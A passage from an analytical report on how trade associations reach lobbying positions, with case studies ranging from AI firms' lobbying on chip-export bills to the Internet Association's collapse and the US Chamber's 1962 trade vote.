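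The third-quarter amounts are from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which took them from the companies' filings. They add up to $5.79 million, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review by a government watchdog, put combined spending by Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for that quarter. Infobae attributes the gap to differences in the companies' accounting methods. The company-by-company figures are safer for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, since both used the same method.

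The growth is recent. Anthropic reported $100,000 in lobbying spending for the first quarter of 2024 and $360,000 a year later, according to Legilist, a website that republishes official filings. Meta still spent $2.26 million more in the third quarter of 2026 than Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

The amounts do not show what the companies wanted. The Revolving Door Project says OpenAI spent the money to block regulation, but POGO notes that AI companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight. A filing lists the bills a company lobbied on, but not whether the company supported them. It also gives a single total for all of them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Anthropic's $1.97 million went on chip exports and how much on children's online safety.

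### Whether the theory fits AI companies

The idea that companies lobby alone for private benefits explains part of what Anthropic did. Its first-quarter filing lists defence procurement, supply-chain risk and acceptable-use policy among the issues it raised with Congress and the White House. Anthropic was seeking help with its own dispute with the Pentagon, and a settlement on its contract would have helped no other company directly. ITI's letter and the associations' court brief dealt with the precedent, as one would expect if lobbying alone and lobbying through associations complement each other.

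Lobbying on chip exports fits the theory less well. The three bills that ITI opposed would apply to whole groups of companies, so the theory suggests joint lobbying, and most of ITI's members apparently did leave the matter to the association. But Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter, filed on July 20, lists the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, so Anthropic was lobbying on all three bills in its own name at least two months before it left ITI over them. Disagreement of the kind that Hanegraaff and colleagues describe explains this better than the type of benefit does. A chip designer loses sales when the government restricts exports, whereas an AI developer that does not sell chips may gain if its foreign competitors cannot buy them.

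The results on concentration and substitutability are harder to apply to frontier AI. It has only a few developers, which should favour lobbying alone. But business customers can often switch between developers' AI models, which favours lobbying together in the tariff model. No one can calculate the firm share for frontier AI as Bombardini and Trebbi did for manufacturing, because technology associations represent many industries at once and their filings do not separate spending on AI from spending on taxes or privacy.

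The rise in direct lobbying is consistent with the theory, but it is weak evidence for it. Anthropic and OpenAI grew quickly over the same period and had more to lobby Congress about. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. Companies in this position would probably have hired more lobbyists even if they were satisfied with their associations. OpenAI's own lobbying has grown alongside its association memberships.

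A firm may lobby directly even for a policy that would also help its competitors. Infobae reports that in the third quarter OpenAI discussed protection from antitrust law for competitors that exchange information, along with safety oversight and cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models. Antitrust protection would help every frontier developer that wants to share safety findings. But there are so few of these developers that each has a strong reason to pursue it directly, and most members of a broad technology association would gain little from it.

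### A new coalition of companies that use AI

When members of an association disagree on an issue, those on one side can form a separate group for it. This is common in trade policy, where the political scientist Iain Osgood has studied the public coalitions that pro-trade American firms form. An exporter can join one to support a trade agreement even if its industry association stays neutral because other members fear imports. The exporter can stay in the association, which may still be useful on taxes or safety standards.

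America's AI Deployer Council is a recent narrow coalition in AI policy, although it may prove permanent. Mills (2026), in *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*, reported its launch on November 19, 2026. Its seven members are FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. They all use AI in their businesses and argue in an open letter that AI policy discussions have so far left such companies out.

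John Bailey, an adviser to the council, gave Mills two examples of its members' concerns. AI developers have to report safety incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses also have to manage the risk. If a developer or the government suddenly shut down a model after an incident, companies that had built it into critical systems could face new dangers. The council also wants to make a better public case for the benefits of AI.

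The tariff model explains little about this group, because a bank and a tractor maker do not compete for the same customers. The type of benefit they seek explains their interests better. A duty to warn customers about incidents would protect every business that uses AI, so no single company has reason to ask for it as a private favour. Ordinary industry associations are a poor fit because the problem affects many industries. A technology association whose members include AI developers would also find it awkward to ask for a duty that would fall on them.

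The council can agree on a position more easily because it has only seven members. Thousands of other companies that use AI could free ride on its campaign, but the seven are large enough that this may not matter much to them. One unexpected shutdown could cost a company that runs an airline or a national delivery network on AI systems far more than its share of a small coalition's budget.

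## How an association settles on a position its members can accept

America's AI Deployer Council began with seven companies that already agreed on what they wanted. Companies join an ordinary trade association for different reasons and may not discover that they disagree until Congress takes up a bill. The association then has to support the bill, oppose it or stay silent, and any member it offends can stop paying dues.

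### The norm of near-unanimity

The classic account of how associations settle on a position comes from *American Business and Public Policy* (Bauer, Pool and Dexter, 1963), a study of how American businesses tried to influence trade policy in the 1950s. Bauer, Pool and Dexter called the working rule of business groups "quasi-unanimity". An association takes a public position only if nearly all its members agree, or at least none objects strongly. Otherwise it stays silent or adopts a lowest-common-denominator position, one so weak or narrow that almost nobody minds it.

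A broad association that sided with either exporters or import-competing manufacturers on trade could lose the other group. Such associations therefore tended to avoid the issue, and the people who cared most about it set up specialised groups, such as the Committee for a National Trade Policy, which campaigned for freer trade. Bauer and his co-authors found many separate business groups with different goals, often short of money, staff and information, although to outsiders business lobbying could look like the work of a few large, rich organisations.

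Near-unanimity is a custom, and an association's bylaws may well let a bare majority decide. Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026), in *Who Governs the Business Association?*, distinguish such written rules from informal norms, like how much dissent members tolerate. They also argue that political scientists accepted the idea of near-unanimity too readily and neglected counterexamples, including some that Bauer and his co-authors had themselves reported.

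An association can reach agreement by removing members as well as by weakening its position. Some members of the Financial Services Roundtable, an association of large American financial companies, thought it had lost focus by admitting regional banks, asset managers and insurers. In December 2017, its board restricted membership to banks with at least $25 billion in assets, plus Visa and Mastercard. This forced out 37 companies, nearly half the membership, including the insurer State Farm, whose chief executive was about to become the Roundtable's chairman.

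The political scientist Cathie Jo Martin attributed minimal positions to the way American business is organised. In some European countries, one employers' organisation has the authority to speak for most companies and can ask its members to accept a cost now for a benefit later. American groups compete for members, so a company that dislikes one group's position can take its dues to another. Staff therefore look for positions that offend nobody, which tend to be modest requests or objections to something every member dislikes.

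A company's position also depends partly on which employees represent it, according to Martin's work on health insurance. The American Prospect cites her argument that the benefits managers and consultants whom companies hired to run their health plans helped business reconsider national health insurance. In the early 1980s, these managers often represented their companies in the Washington Business Group on Health, which opposed the Reagan administration's attempts to deregulate health care. Tax lobbyists from the same companies might have taken a different view.

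### One membership, three positions

A small example shows how much the decision rule matters. Suppose that an association has five members, whose ideal levels of regulation are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a scale of strictness. There is no regulation now, which counts as 0, and a bill proposes 6. Each member backs whichever option is closer to its ideal. The member that wants 4 therefore supports the bill, while the member that wants 2 opposes it because 2 is closer to 0 than to 6.

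The members pay different shares of the association's dues. The table also includes a weaker bill, with strictness 3.

| Member's ideal | Share of dues | Bill with strictness 6 | Bill with strictness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | Against | Against |
| 2 | 20% | Against | For |
| 4 | 15% | For | For |
| 6 | 15% | For | For |
| 8 | 10% | For | For |

The association's position on the stricter bill can be silence, support or opposition, although no member has changed its mind.

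| How the association decides | Bill with strictness 6 | Bill with strictness 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | Silence | Silence |
| Four of the five must agree | Silence | Support, 4 to 1 |
| Majority, one vote each | Support, 3 to 2 | Support, 4 to 1 |
| Majority, votes weighted by dues | Opposition, 60 to 40 | Support, 60 to 40 |

A member whose ideal strictness is m supports any bill with a strictness below 2m. If four of the five members must agree, the association can support only bills below 4, because the member that wants 2 would oppose anything stricter. Three members want a regulation of at least 4, so this near-unanimity rule produces a weaker position than most members want. If all five must agree, the association cannot support any regulation, because the member that wants 0 will always object (a "laggard veto").

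However, the three members that support the stricter bill could also use a veto to stop the association from opposing it. A laggard veto therefore explains why an association fails to support a regulation, but not why it lobbies against one that many of its members favour.

### Why associations oppose rules when they could stay silent

Unequal influence is one explanation. In the example, the two members that oppose the stricter bill pay 60% of the dues. If the staff know that the association would lose more than half its income without them, these members can have more influence even without votes weighted by dues. Researchers have measured how often associations give large payers more votes, which is a separate question.

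An association can also end up opposing a bill because of a position it adopted years earlier. Suppose its board once approved a general statement against new regulation, and staff apply it to every bill unless the members agree to an exception. If exceptions require unanimity, the member that wants 0 can block one alone, and the association opposes the bill. The laggard has no more power than before, but its veto now produces opposition because the association opposes bills by default.

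Staff can also influence the position, since a president who dislikes regulation may choose stronger words than the members would. Egerod and colleagues are sceptical of the author Alyssa Katz's claim that Tom Donohue, who ran the US Chamber of Commerce for many years, used it to promote his own conservative views. They doubt that managers completely control many associations, because companies can easily leave.

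Finally, members on one side may care much more than those on the other. A company that expects a bill to reduce its sales will send someone to every committee meeting, while one that mildly prefers the bill may not think it worth an argument with a customer or supplier. If the chair asks for objections to a letter against the bill and hears none, that counts as consensus, even if some members mildly prefer the bill.

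The "broad consensus" ITI cited on chip exports could have been of this kind, with a few companies strongly against the three bills and most of the others not objecting.

### Comparing associations with their members

Outsiders can compare associations' positions on climate policy with those of their members, because many companies have published theirs. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which campaigns for stronger climate policy, reported that associations commonly take climate positions that may not represent all their members, or even their boards. It considered this especially true of groups that cover many industries, such as the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers. It also found that some associations had been inconsistent over time.

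The voting example suggests that broader groups will have more disagreement, since their members' ideals are further apart. Requiring near-unanimity should then make these groups the quietest on climate. If they campaign against climate rules that some of their members support, at least one of the other explanations must apply. The Union's statement supports the existence of mismatches, but it does not show how large they are or how many members disagree. The Union would also benefit from finding mismatches, because an association that does not represent its members is easier to dismiss.

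The mismatch between an association's position and those of its members is hard to quantify. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, grades companies on their own lobbying and grades associations separately. It compares what each organisation has said to policymakers with benchmarks drawn from climate science and government policy. The grades therefore depend on InfluenceMap's choice of benchmarks and its reading of the documents. They are more useful for comparing organisations than for working out how an association's members would have voted on a bill.

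General support for regulation can also mislead researchers. In the example, four of the five members want some regulation, but an association that opposed the stricter bill would defy only three of them. The fourth, which wants 2, could sincerely call for regulation on its website and still be glad of the association's opposition. A company may also describe itself as more supportive in public than it is in private. Leaving an association is better evidence of disagreement, and several companies left the US Chamber over climate policy in 2009.

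The American Health Care Act, the 2017 Republican bill to replace much of the Affordable Care Act, provides a more direct comparison, though a small one. The National Business Group on Health, an association of large employers, endorsed the bill. According to the Star Tribune's *That trade group endorsement?*, a spokesman said that the group itself supported it and that "you would have to ask each of the 412 member companies individually" for their views. The newspaper contacted the members in Minnesota, including 3M, Target and the Mayo Clinic. Most did not respond, and others said only that they had taken no position.

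This shows that an association can endorse a bill without its members being willing to do so publicly. It was not a survey, though, and companies may have had reasons to avoid a reporter's question about a controversial bill. Lawmakers who took the endorsement to mean that 412 companies supported the bill would have assumed more than the group claimed.

Scholars have long disagreed about the growth of the American welfare state. Egerod and colleagues cite one such debate, between David Broockman and Peter Swenson, as a reason to study whether associations reflect what their members want. Swenson argues that associations often opposed social reforms without strong support from their members. If he is right, an association's public opposition is poor evidence of what most of its member companies wanted, and historians have reason to be cautious about using association statements as a record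 of business opinion.

### The end of the Internet Association

An association can stay together by keeping silent on an issue that divides its members, but the silence becomes damaging if that issue is the one they care about most. The Internet Association closed in 2021, nine years after Google, Facebook, eBay and others launched it to represent internet companies in Washington. By the end it had about 40 members, from Amazon to the home-cleaning service Handy.

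In the association's early years, its members largely agreed that they wanted little regulation. By January 2021 they no longer agreed, as Axios' *The fractured tech lobby's uphill battles* (2021) reported. Facebook had signalled that it was open to federal privacy rules and to modest changes to Section 230, the law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Smaller companies feared that only the largest companies could afford to comply with new rules. One person familiar with the association's work told Axios that Facebook's requests for regulation put the smaller companies in a bad position.

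The members disagreed even more about antitrust law. Some smaller companies wanted the government to act against Google, while Google wanted help defending itself. The association did no work on antitrust, as would be expected if it needed near-unanimous support to take a position. Large companies lobbied on the issue separately, and a congressional aide told Axios that anyone who wanted to get something done would call the companies directly.

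Microsoft and Uber left the association in November 2021. In Axios' *Scoop* (2021), a Microsoft spokesperson said the company periodically reviewed its memberships to ensure they matched its policy agenda. The association said it still had nearly 40 members and hoped the two would return. A month later, its board voted to dissolve the association. In its statement, the board mentioned only the "tremendous growth and change" in the industry.

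News reports from 2021 attributed the Internet Association's closure mainly to financial trouble and its members' competing interests. *Internet Association, once a top tech lobby, to fold* (Axios, 2021) cites a source who said that Microsoft's departure had created a financial crisis and that the association had already been paralyzed on major issues. *Tech Loses Once-Powerful Lobbying Group Amid Industry Divisions* (Bloomberg Law, 2021) also reports competing interests and financial trouble after the two departures. In *Is Big Tech too big to work together?* (Marketplace, 2021), Emily Birnbaum, the Politico reporter who broke the story, said the biggest contributors refused to fill the gap Microsoft left because they no longer found the association valuable.

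The sums suggest that disagreement was the deeper cause. CEO Update's *Internet Association to go offline, dissolve by the end of the year* says that the association's 2020 tax disclosure showed more than $10 million in revenue, and that some of the largest members reportedly paid up to $1 million in dues. If Microsoft paid that much, its exit cost the association at most a tenth of its income. According to Birnbaum, Facebook spent $19.7 million on lobbying in 2020 and Amazon spent $17.9 million, so either could have afforded to replace Microsoft's dues.

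The association had other problems besides disagreement. Its president and its top lobbyist had both left for TikTok, and CEO Update mentioned reports that staff were unhappy with the new leadership. Its board consisted mostly of the companies' heads of government relations, while chief executives were more involved in the cable and wireless associations. It was also poorly funded for such a rich industry, collecting just over $9 million in dues in 2019, compared with $63 million for the cable industry's association.

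Silicon UK's *Internet Association To Break Up Amidst Tech Industry Tensions* reported that Luther Lowe, who ran public policy at the review site Yelp, blamed the breakup on the association's refusal to take sides on antitrust. Yelp had long accused Google of unfair competition, so Lowe had an interest in the matter. It is also unclear whether taking sides would have saved the association. Google's critics could have left if it had defended Google, and Google, one of its largest members, could have left if it had supported the critics.

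Birnbaum expected two other groups, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, to fill some of the gap. They represented many of the same large companies, but NetChoice appealed mainly to Republicans and the Chamber of Progress mainly to Democrats.

### The case for consensus

Consensus also has advantages for both lawmakers and members. A company that wants an exemption for its own product has to persuade competitors who would gain nothing from it. If they refuse, the association doesn't take the request to Congress. The requests that members agree on are more likely to matter to the whole industry.

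This filter fails when members trade favours, because a long list of narrow demands can then win wide agreement. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider described how American producers in 1929 and 1930 tolerated each other's requests for tariffs, since each wanted a tariff of its own.

Consensus may also make an association more believable. In *Group Talk*, Libgober and Li (2024) ask why a lawmaker would trust companies that want a policy more than the lawmaker does. In their model, each firm has some private evidence about whether the policy would work. The firms can send separate messages, or they can vote and let an association report the result.

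Suppose there are ten firms, each firm's evidence is right 70% of the time, and everyone starts out thinking the policy is as likely to work as not. The lawmaker will adopt the policy if its chance of working is above 60%. The firms would accept a chance of only 20%.

If the firms write separately, the lawmaker learns nothing. A firm's letter can change the decision only if the other letters have nearly convinced the lawmaker. In that case the policy has at least a 22% chance of working, even if the firm's own evidence is unfavourable. That is enough for the firm, so it writes in favour whatever its evidence says. Libgober and Li prove that separate messages cannot persuade the lawmaker when every firm's threshold is below

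t(1 − p)² / [t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p²],

where t is the lawmaker's threshold and p is the accuracy of the evidence. With t at 0.6 and p at 0.7, this equals about 0.22.

Now suppose an association endorses the policy if at least five of the ten firms vote for it. A firm's vote is decisive only when four of the others have voted for the policy and five against. If its own evidence is unfavourable, the evidence is four to six against the policy, which then has about a 16% chance of working. This is too low even for the firm, so it votes no. If its evidence is favourable, the chance is 50%, and it votes yes. Each firm therefore votes honestly. A lawmaker who knows the rule and hears only that the association endorses the policy can conclude that it has about an 86% chance of working.

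If the association required unanimity, lawmakers would learn nothing from its endorsement. In a group of ten firms, each firm's vote would matter only if the other nine had all voted yes, and the firm would take that as a reason to ignore its own unfavourable evidence. Every firm would therefore vote yes. In this model, an association gains credibility from a suitable voting rule that lawmakers know about, and requiring more agreement does not always increase that credibility.

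Libgober and Li give the example of the US Chamber's first meeting, in January 1913, where members voted 715 to 9 for a permanent commission to study tariffs. President Woodrow Wilson and the Democrats in Congress were sceptical at first but eventually created one. The vote may have helped persuade them, but a single case is not enough to isolate its effect. Libgober and Li also cite reports that the Chamber has since tied its positions more closely to how much individual members contribute. If so, its endorsements now give lawmakers less information about business as a whole and more about the companies that pay the most.

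## How the largest members steer an association

A large company can influence its association without outvoting anyone. If it pays a big share of the dues, as two members did in the five-member example, it may sway the association without ever threatening to leave. It can also seek a seat on the board, which approves contentious positions. A company with twenty lobbyists can send one to every committee meeting and offer to write the first draft of a letter, while a small member may not read the letter until the association has sent it. Some bylaws also give more votes to members that pay more.

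Researchers have looked for signs of this influence in associations' spending, bylaws and boards.

### Spending and the profits of the largest firms

Michael Barnett, in *One Voice, But Whose Voice?* (2013), compared the activity of 148 major industry trade associations over time with profits in their industries. The associations spent more when the profitability of the four largest firms fell, but their spending was unrelated to the profitability of the industry as a whole. Barnett took this to mean that large firms control associations' agendas and may use them for their own ends.

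The result suggests that the largest members have more influence, since an association that served all its members equally would presumably react when the whole industry did badly. Extra funding cannot easily explain the result, because an association has no obvious reason to expect more money from its largest members when they are earning less.

But the correlation concerns how much associations spend, not what they ask for. In Olson's theory, the firm with the most to gain largely determines how much an industry spends on lobbying, even if every member wants the same law. Suppose a new safety rule affects the biggest chemical companies first, and smaller ones expect it to reach them a year later. The association's spending would rise as the four largest firms' profits fell, even though the association had not overruled any member.

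Lawton and colleagues read Barnett's finding as a sign that associations may allow "social coercion", in which large firms push their own agendas on the rest. That may happen, but it would only be coercion if smaller members wanted something else, and figures on profits and spending don't show what they wanted.

### Votes and dues

Egerod and colleagues examined how associations govern themselves in a draft working paper from June 2026. They asked the Internal Revenue Service for the governing documents of 328 randomly chosen American business associations and received them for 112. The agency had no records for most of the others. Whether it had records seems to depend on when an association was founded, so the percentages below may not hold for associations in general.

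| Voting rule | Share of associations |
|---|---|
| One vote for each member | 46% |
| Equal votes for ordinary members, none for classes such as honorary members | 22% |
| Every member sits on the board and has one vote | 9% |
| Votes in proportion to payments or size | 10% |
| Only the board votes, so ordinary members cannot choose leaders | 6% |

About three in four associations had recognisably equal voting. The US Chamber of Commerce's model bylaws let local chambers either give each member one vote or increase a member's votes with the amount it pays, up to ten.

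The 1993 bylaws of the Reserve City Bankers, which later became the Financial Services Roundtable, gave larger banks more votes. The 40 largest eligible banks could each send four voting representatives, the next 40 three, and the next 45 two. If all of them sent full delegations, the 40 largest would have 160 of the 370 votes, or 43%, and would need only nine banks from the second group for a majority. These totals exclude some older members that had one vote each.

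Associations have reasons not to give their largest members more control. A small firm may not want to join a group in which it has almost no say, and a group without small firms cannot easily claim to represent an industry.

Dues are much less equal than votes. Of the 1,013 associations for which Egerod and colleagues had data, 87% had tiered dues. In the median association, the highest rate was 3.8 times the lowest, and in the most extreme case, about 6,000 times. Richer associations had steeper scales. By the working paper's estimate, an association with ten times the budget of another would have a ratio of highest to lowest rate about 74% higher.

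The two highest rates were usually close, with a median ratio of 1.3. This suggests that associations more often have a group of large payers than a single dominant member. The members of such a group have to agree before they can use their money as a threat.

An association's reliance on its large members depends on how many pay the top dues rate, as well as on how high that rate is. Suppose the top rate is 3.8 times the bottom one. If 10 of 100 members pay the top rate and the rest pay the bottom one, the ten supply about 30% of the dues, and the association could survive losing all of them. If 50 members pay the top rate, they supply 79%.

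### Who sits on the board

Associations' tax filings name their directors but usually not the directors' employers. Egerod and colleagues matched the names to a database of company executives and directors, then matched the companies to their finances and lobbying reports. Their panel covered 1,695 associations from 2010 to 2020.

Listed companies with a seat on an association's board had about 8.5 times the assets of other listed companies in the same industry. They were also 30 percentage points more likely to report federal lobbying in a given year than listed companies without a seat, of which only 7.7% did so. Within the same industry, the difference was 25 points.

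These comparisons do not show how the companies got their seats. Members may have elected them because they were influential, or large companies may have been the only ones with executives to spare. The figures also do not show that large companies hold most board seats. In the median association, Egerod and colleagues could connect only 4% of their records of leaders to listed companies. The other leaders included people from private companies, state chapters and other associations.

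Most boards change considerably within a few years. In more than half of the associations, every four-year period ended with fewer than half of the original directors still on the board. Chief executives tend to stay longer. About half of the associations kept the same one for at least one six-year period, while only 17% kept half their directors for that long. Long-serving staff may therefore know more than the board about earlier decisions and which members to consult. A company can also replace its representative and keep its seat, so particular companies may keep control for longer than any of their representatives serve.

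### What changes when a lobbying firm joins

The working paper includes an event study that compares associations before and after a listed firm that lobbies, or used to, joins the board. It measures whether the association itself reports any federal lobbying in a given year.

Egerod and colleagues first used associations and years without such a firm on the board to estimate

expected lobbying = the association's usual level + the general level for that year.

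They then compared this with what happened after the firm joined. Suppose 10% of a set of associations lobbied before the firms joined, and the share lobbying elsewhere has since risen by one percentage point. The expected share is then 11%. If 13% lobby after the firms join, the estimated effect is two percentage points.

Associations became more likely to lobby after such a firm joined. The effect appeared mainly when the firm was large for its industry and when the association had low board turnover. In associations with high turnover, a large firm's arrival made no detectable difference. The working paper shows the sizes of these effects only in a chart, whose scale runs to about four percentage points.

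Two checks make the result more believable. The associations were not already becoming more likely to lobby before the firms arrived, and there was no significant effect after the firms left. But the checks cannot rule out that a company accepts a seat because it knows the association plans to start lobbying, since the lobbying might not start until the company has joined.

The finding on turnover has another weakness. Egerod and colleagues counted an association as having low turnover if at least one listed company kept appearing on its board over four years. The new firm could meet this condition itself by staying on the board, which would also give it more time to change the association than a firm that soon left. The result may therefore partly reflect how long new firms stayed.

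The main test did not show that large firms had more effect in associations with strongly tiered dues, which counts against the idea that a company's money gives it influence. However, this result depends on how the researchers matched associations to lobbying reports. When they used an automated method with looser criteria, large firms had more effect where dues were strongly tiered. Another check also showed a larger effect, but it was not statistically significant. The role of dues is therefore unresolved, and even a clear result would concern only whether an association lobbied, not which side it took.

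### The banks that removed the insurers

The Financial Services Roundtable removed nearly half its members in December 2017, which shows that a board seat may not protect a company from removal. Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, reported that the new directors that year included executives of the insurers Massachusetts Mutual, Principal and Allianz Life, and that the chairman was Brian Moynihan of Bank of America.

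The board approved the new membership rule with about two months' notice. Moynihan led the move, according to HousingWire's *Big bank influence grows*, which drew on a Politico report.

William Demchak, the chief executive of the bank PNC, later said the broad membership had been a problem because the Roundtable "couldn't pick anything that was controversial" without angering half the group. He was speaking to Bloomberg, in an article republished as American Banker's *New bank lobbying group excludes Goldman and Morgan Stanley*. The Roundtable could still take sides on some issues that were controversial in Congress, evidently because its members disagreed less about these than about other matters. Bloomberg's *Two Powerful Wall Street Lobbying Groups Are Merging Into One* (2018) noted its strong support for President Trump's tax cuts and for Republican efforts to loosen the banking rules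 passed after the 2008 financial crisis.

In March 2018, the Roundtable announced a merger with the Clearing House Association, another bank group. According to sources cited in American Banker's *Trade group merger underscores big banks' lobbying shift*, the chief executives of the biggest banks had pushed for it. Greg Baer, who had once run regulatory policy at JPMorgan Chase, became head of the combined group, now called the Bank Policy Institute.

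The biggest banks still had to bargain with regional ones. Regional banks often have small Washington offices, so they wanted the new group to be active in Congress and have a political action committee to donate to candidates. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase and some other big-bank executives preferred detailed research aimed at regulators. The banks also disagreed about board seats, and some regional banks discussed leaving. The institute's 17-member board eventually included executives of both the largest and regional banks, according to BankBeat.

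A determined group of banks took control of the membership rules and used them against companies in other businesses. Size alone does not explain who lost, because State Farm and Massachusetts Mutual are very large and the new rule admitted much smaller banks with $25 billion in assets. The Financial Services Forum narrowed its membership in a similar way. It had once included insurers and asset managers but, according to American Banker's *Financial Services Forum CEO Fromer departing*, came to focus on the eight largest institutions.

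### The Chamber's trade vote of 1962

The Roundtable's board could change the membership by itself, but the US Chamber of Commerce's board had to ask its members to ratify its position on President Kennedy's trade bill. The bill gave the president broad power to negotiate lower tariffs. Egerod and colleagues reconstruct the dispute from newspapers and congressional records.

In 1960, the Chamber approved a general statement in favour of lower trade barriers. Many members disliked this policy, and Time had reported discontent among protectionist delegates at the Chamber's 47th annual meeting, a few years before the Kennedy bill. In early 1962, the board passed an emergency resolution that allowed the Chamber to support the bill while opposing its generous aid for firms and workers hurt by imports. A Chamber representative then testified for the bill in Congress. Under the Chamber's rules,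 the resolution would expire at the next annual meeting unless the members approved it.

About 1,000 delegates debated the resolution for two hours that May. Protectionists objected to further tariff cuts, and others thought such a divided organisation should take no position. The delegates voted the resolution down.

A board member then pointed out that the 1960 statement was still in force, so the Chamber would go on supporting Kennedy's bill but have no mandate to oppose the aid, which many members disliked. The outgoing president asked for a second vote and lost again. After more debate, the board held a third vote and won, though one opponent complained that half the delegates had already left the room.

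The members' formal veto was therefore weaker than it seemed. They could reject the new resolution but not the old policy behind it, and the board could keep calling votes until it won. Congress also kept the aid that the delegates had voted to oppose, and the Chamber's leaders do not seem to have minded this loss much.

Egerod and colleagues suggest that different rules might have changed the Trade Expansion Act or even prevented it. The Chamber was one of the most influential groups lobbying for the bill, but both parties overwhelmingly supported it, so it might well have passed without the Chamber.

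Members had more success against the leadership during the New Deal. Time's *Business & Finance* described an annual meeting where the Chamber's president hoped to avoid an open break with the Roosevelt administration by moderating the Chamber's resolutions. Delegates rewrote many of them on the floor, and the Chamber came out against the Social Security bill and several other measures.

Both disputes were between leaders and ordinary members, which is not quite the same as a split between large and small firms. The accounts do not record how large companies' delegates voted.

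### Large-firm control or a laggard veto

An association will not support a rule that its largest members oppose, whether those members control it or have the same veto as every other member. The two explanations differ on whether the association stays silent. The table covers cases where both sides feel strongly and the association has no earlier policy to fall back on.

| Largest members | Smaller members | If the largest members control the association | If any strong objection can block a position |
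|---|---|---|---|
| Support the rule | Oppose it | Support | Silence |
| Oppose the rule | Support it | Opposition | Silence |
| Disagree with each other | Also disagree | Depends on which large members prevail | Silence |
| Oppose the rule | Also oppose it | Opposition | Opposition |

Barnett's study and the event study suggest that large firms influence associations, but both measure how active associations are, not which positions they take. An association could lobby more because a large firm had joined its board and still take only positions that no member strongly opposed, so neither study rules out a veto by individual members.

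The case studies offer more evidence about positions, but it is mixed. The Chamber supported Kennedy's bill despite strong objections, which would not have happened if the objectors had a real veto. The National Association of Manufacturers took no position on the same bill, as would be expected if it required near-unanimity. The Internet Association stayed silent on antitrust even though Google, one of its largest members, wanted help. The Roundtable apparently avoided issues that divided its members until the banks removed the companies they disagreed with.

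A veto may last only while the largest members value a broad membership more than getting their way. They can accept the association taking no position if they have their own lobbyists or belong to a narrower group that will act. If the issue becomes important enough, they may change the rules, expel the objectors or leave. This would explain why associations often seem to need consensus and why the largest members can sometimes prevail without it, but a few well-known disputes are too small a sample to establish it.

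Large members do not always want less regulation than small ones. The working paper retells the history of the National Association of Manufacturers from Jennifer Delton's book *The Industrialists*. In the 1950s, several of the association's presidents belonged to the John Birch Society, a far-right anti-communist group that opposed forced racial integration. It was also losing 12–13% of its members a year, mostly because of mergers and cost-cutting, and needed large manufacturers that could pay higher dues.

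The association's executive committee approved a reorganisation in 1961 that included new bylaws. By 1964, executives from companies such as General Electric and US Steel had replaced the old conservatives on the committee. The association took no position on the Civil Rights Act of 1964 before it passed, but afterwards it ran seminars that taught companies how to comply and encouraged them to hire Black workers. Most members were still smaller, more conservative manufacturers, and the association might well not have helped if members had voted on it or if the most reluctant could have vetoed it.

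Delton gives much of the credit to the association's managers, who allied themselves with the large companies. Pressure to comply with the new law could also have changed the association's behaviour, so its need for dues is only part of the explanation.

### Dues and boards at technology associations

If five members of the Internet Association each paid the reported top rate of $1 million, they supplied nearly half of its 2020 income. Because of their money, the largest members could let the association close after Microsoft left, but they apparently could not choose its position on antitrust, the issue that divided its members most.

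Most of the association's board members were heads of government relations who already ran their companies' own lobbying, so they could easily take an issue elsewhere if the association would not act.

ITI sent a letter opposing the three chip-export bills even though Anthropic supported them, so its members cannot each have a strict veto. The letter could be consistent with a rule of near-unanimity if almost no other member supported the bills. It could also be consistent with control by the largest members if they opposed the bills and others quietly supported them. To know which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know how the members divided, how much each paid and who approved the letter.

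Public records can partly show which members steer an association. Its annual tax filing names its directors, whose employers are often easy to find. The bylaws may be available from the Internal Revenue Service, but Egerod and colleagues obtained governing documents for only about a third of the associations they asked about. Their board analysis would also miss Anthropic and OpenAI for the years it covers, because its main results include only publicly traded companies.

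## Keeping a company's name off an unpopular position

ITI's letter against the three chip-export bills stated the association's position, but outsiders do not know which members asked for it. This gives members deniability. If a company's customers or employees object to the letter, the company can reply that ITI was speaking for itself, even though the company helps fund ITI.

An association can protect a company's reputation by hiding which members hold a position, by spreading the blame over all members, or by making a private interest look like the view of a whole sector.

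Suppose ten airlines belong to an association that lobbies against a fuel tax, but only two asked for the campaign. Even if the association publishes its member list, outsiders can't identify those two unless they learn what happened in committee. Travellers assume that every member agrees, so they blame all ten and have no rival airline to switch to in protest. Lawmakers may take the campaign for the industry's view because ten airlines belong, and might think differently if they knew that eight had never asked for it.

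| Effect | What has to stay secret | If the member list is public |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding who holds the position | Which members asked for it | Still works, but less well for companies on the board |
| Spreading the blame | Nothing | Works, and more members help |
| Looking like a sector's view | How few members asked | Works better, because the list shows how broad the group is |

A front group needs more secrecy than this, since it conceals that a company is involved at all.

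People may accept a request more readily from a sector than from one company. In Associations Now's *Survey* (2015), Doug Pinkham, president of the Public Affairs Council, said that surveys show the public trusts associations and other nonprofits more than business. In his council's poll, 80% approved of a company lobbying to protect jobs and 71% approved of lobbying for a level playing field with competitors. Respondents were less supportive of lobbying to cut costs or win government funding. A company can present a tax cut as a way to protect jobs or to cut costs, and an association that speaks for many employers can more easily make the argument about jobs. However, Pinkham did not say which surveys on trust he meant, and the poll did not compare the same request from a company and from an association.

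### What companies do after a boycott

An unpopular company can embarrass the politicians who deal with it. *Corporate Political Power* (Shanor, McDonnell and Werner, 2021) gives the example of BP, whose oil platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. Less than a month later, Representative Charles Gonzalez returned a campaign donation from the company.

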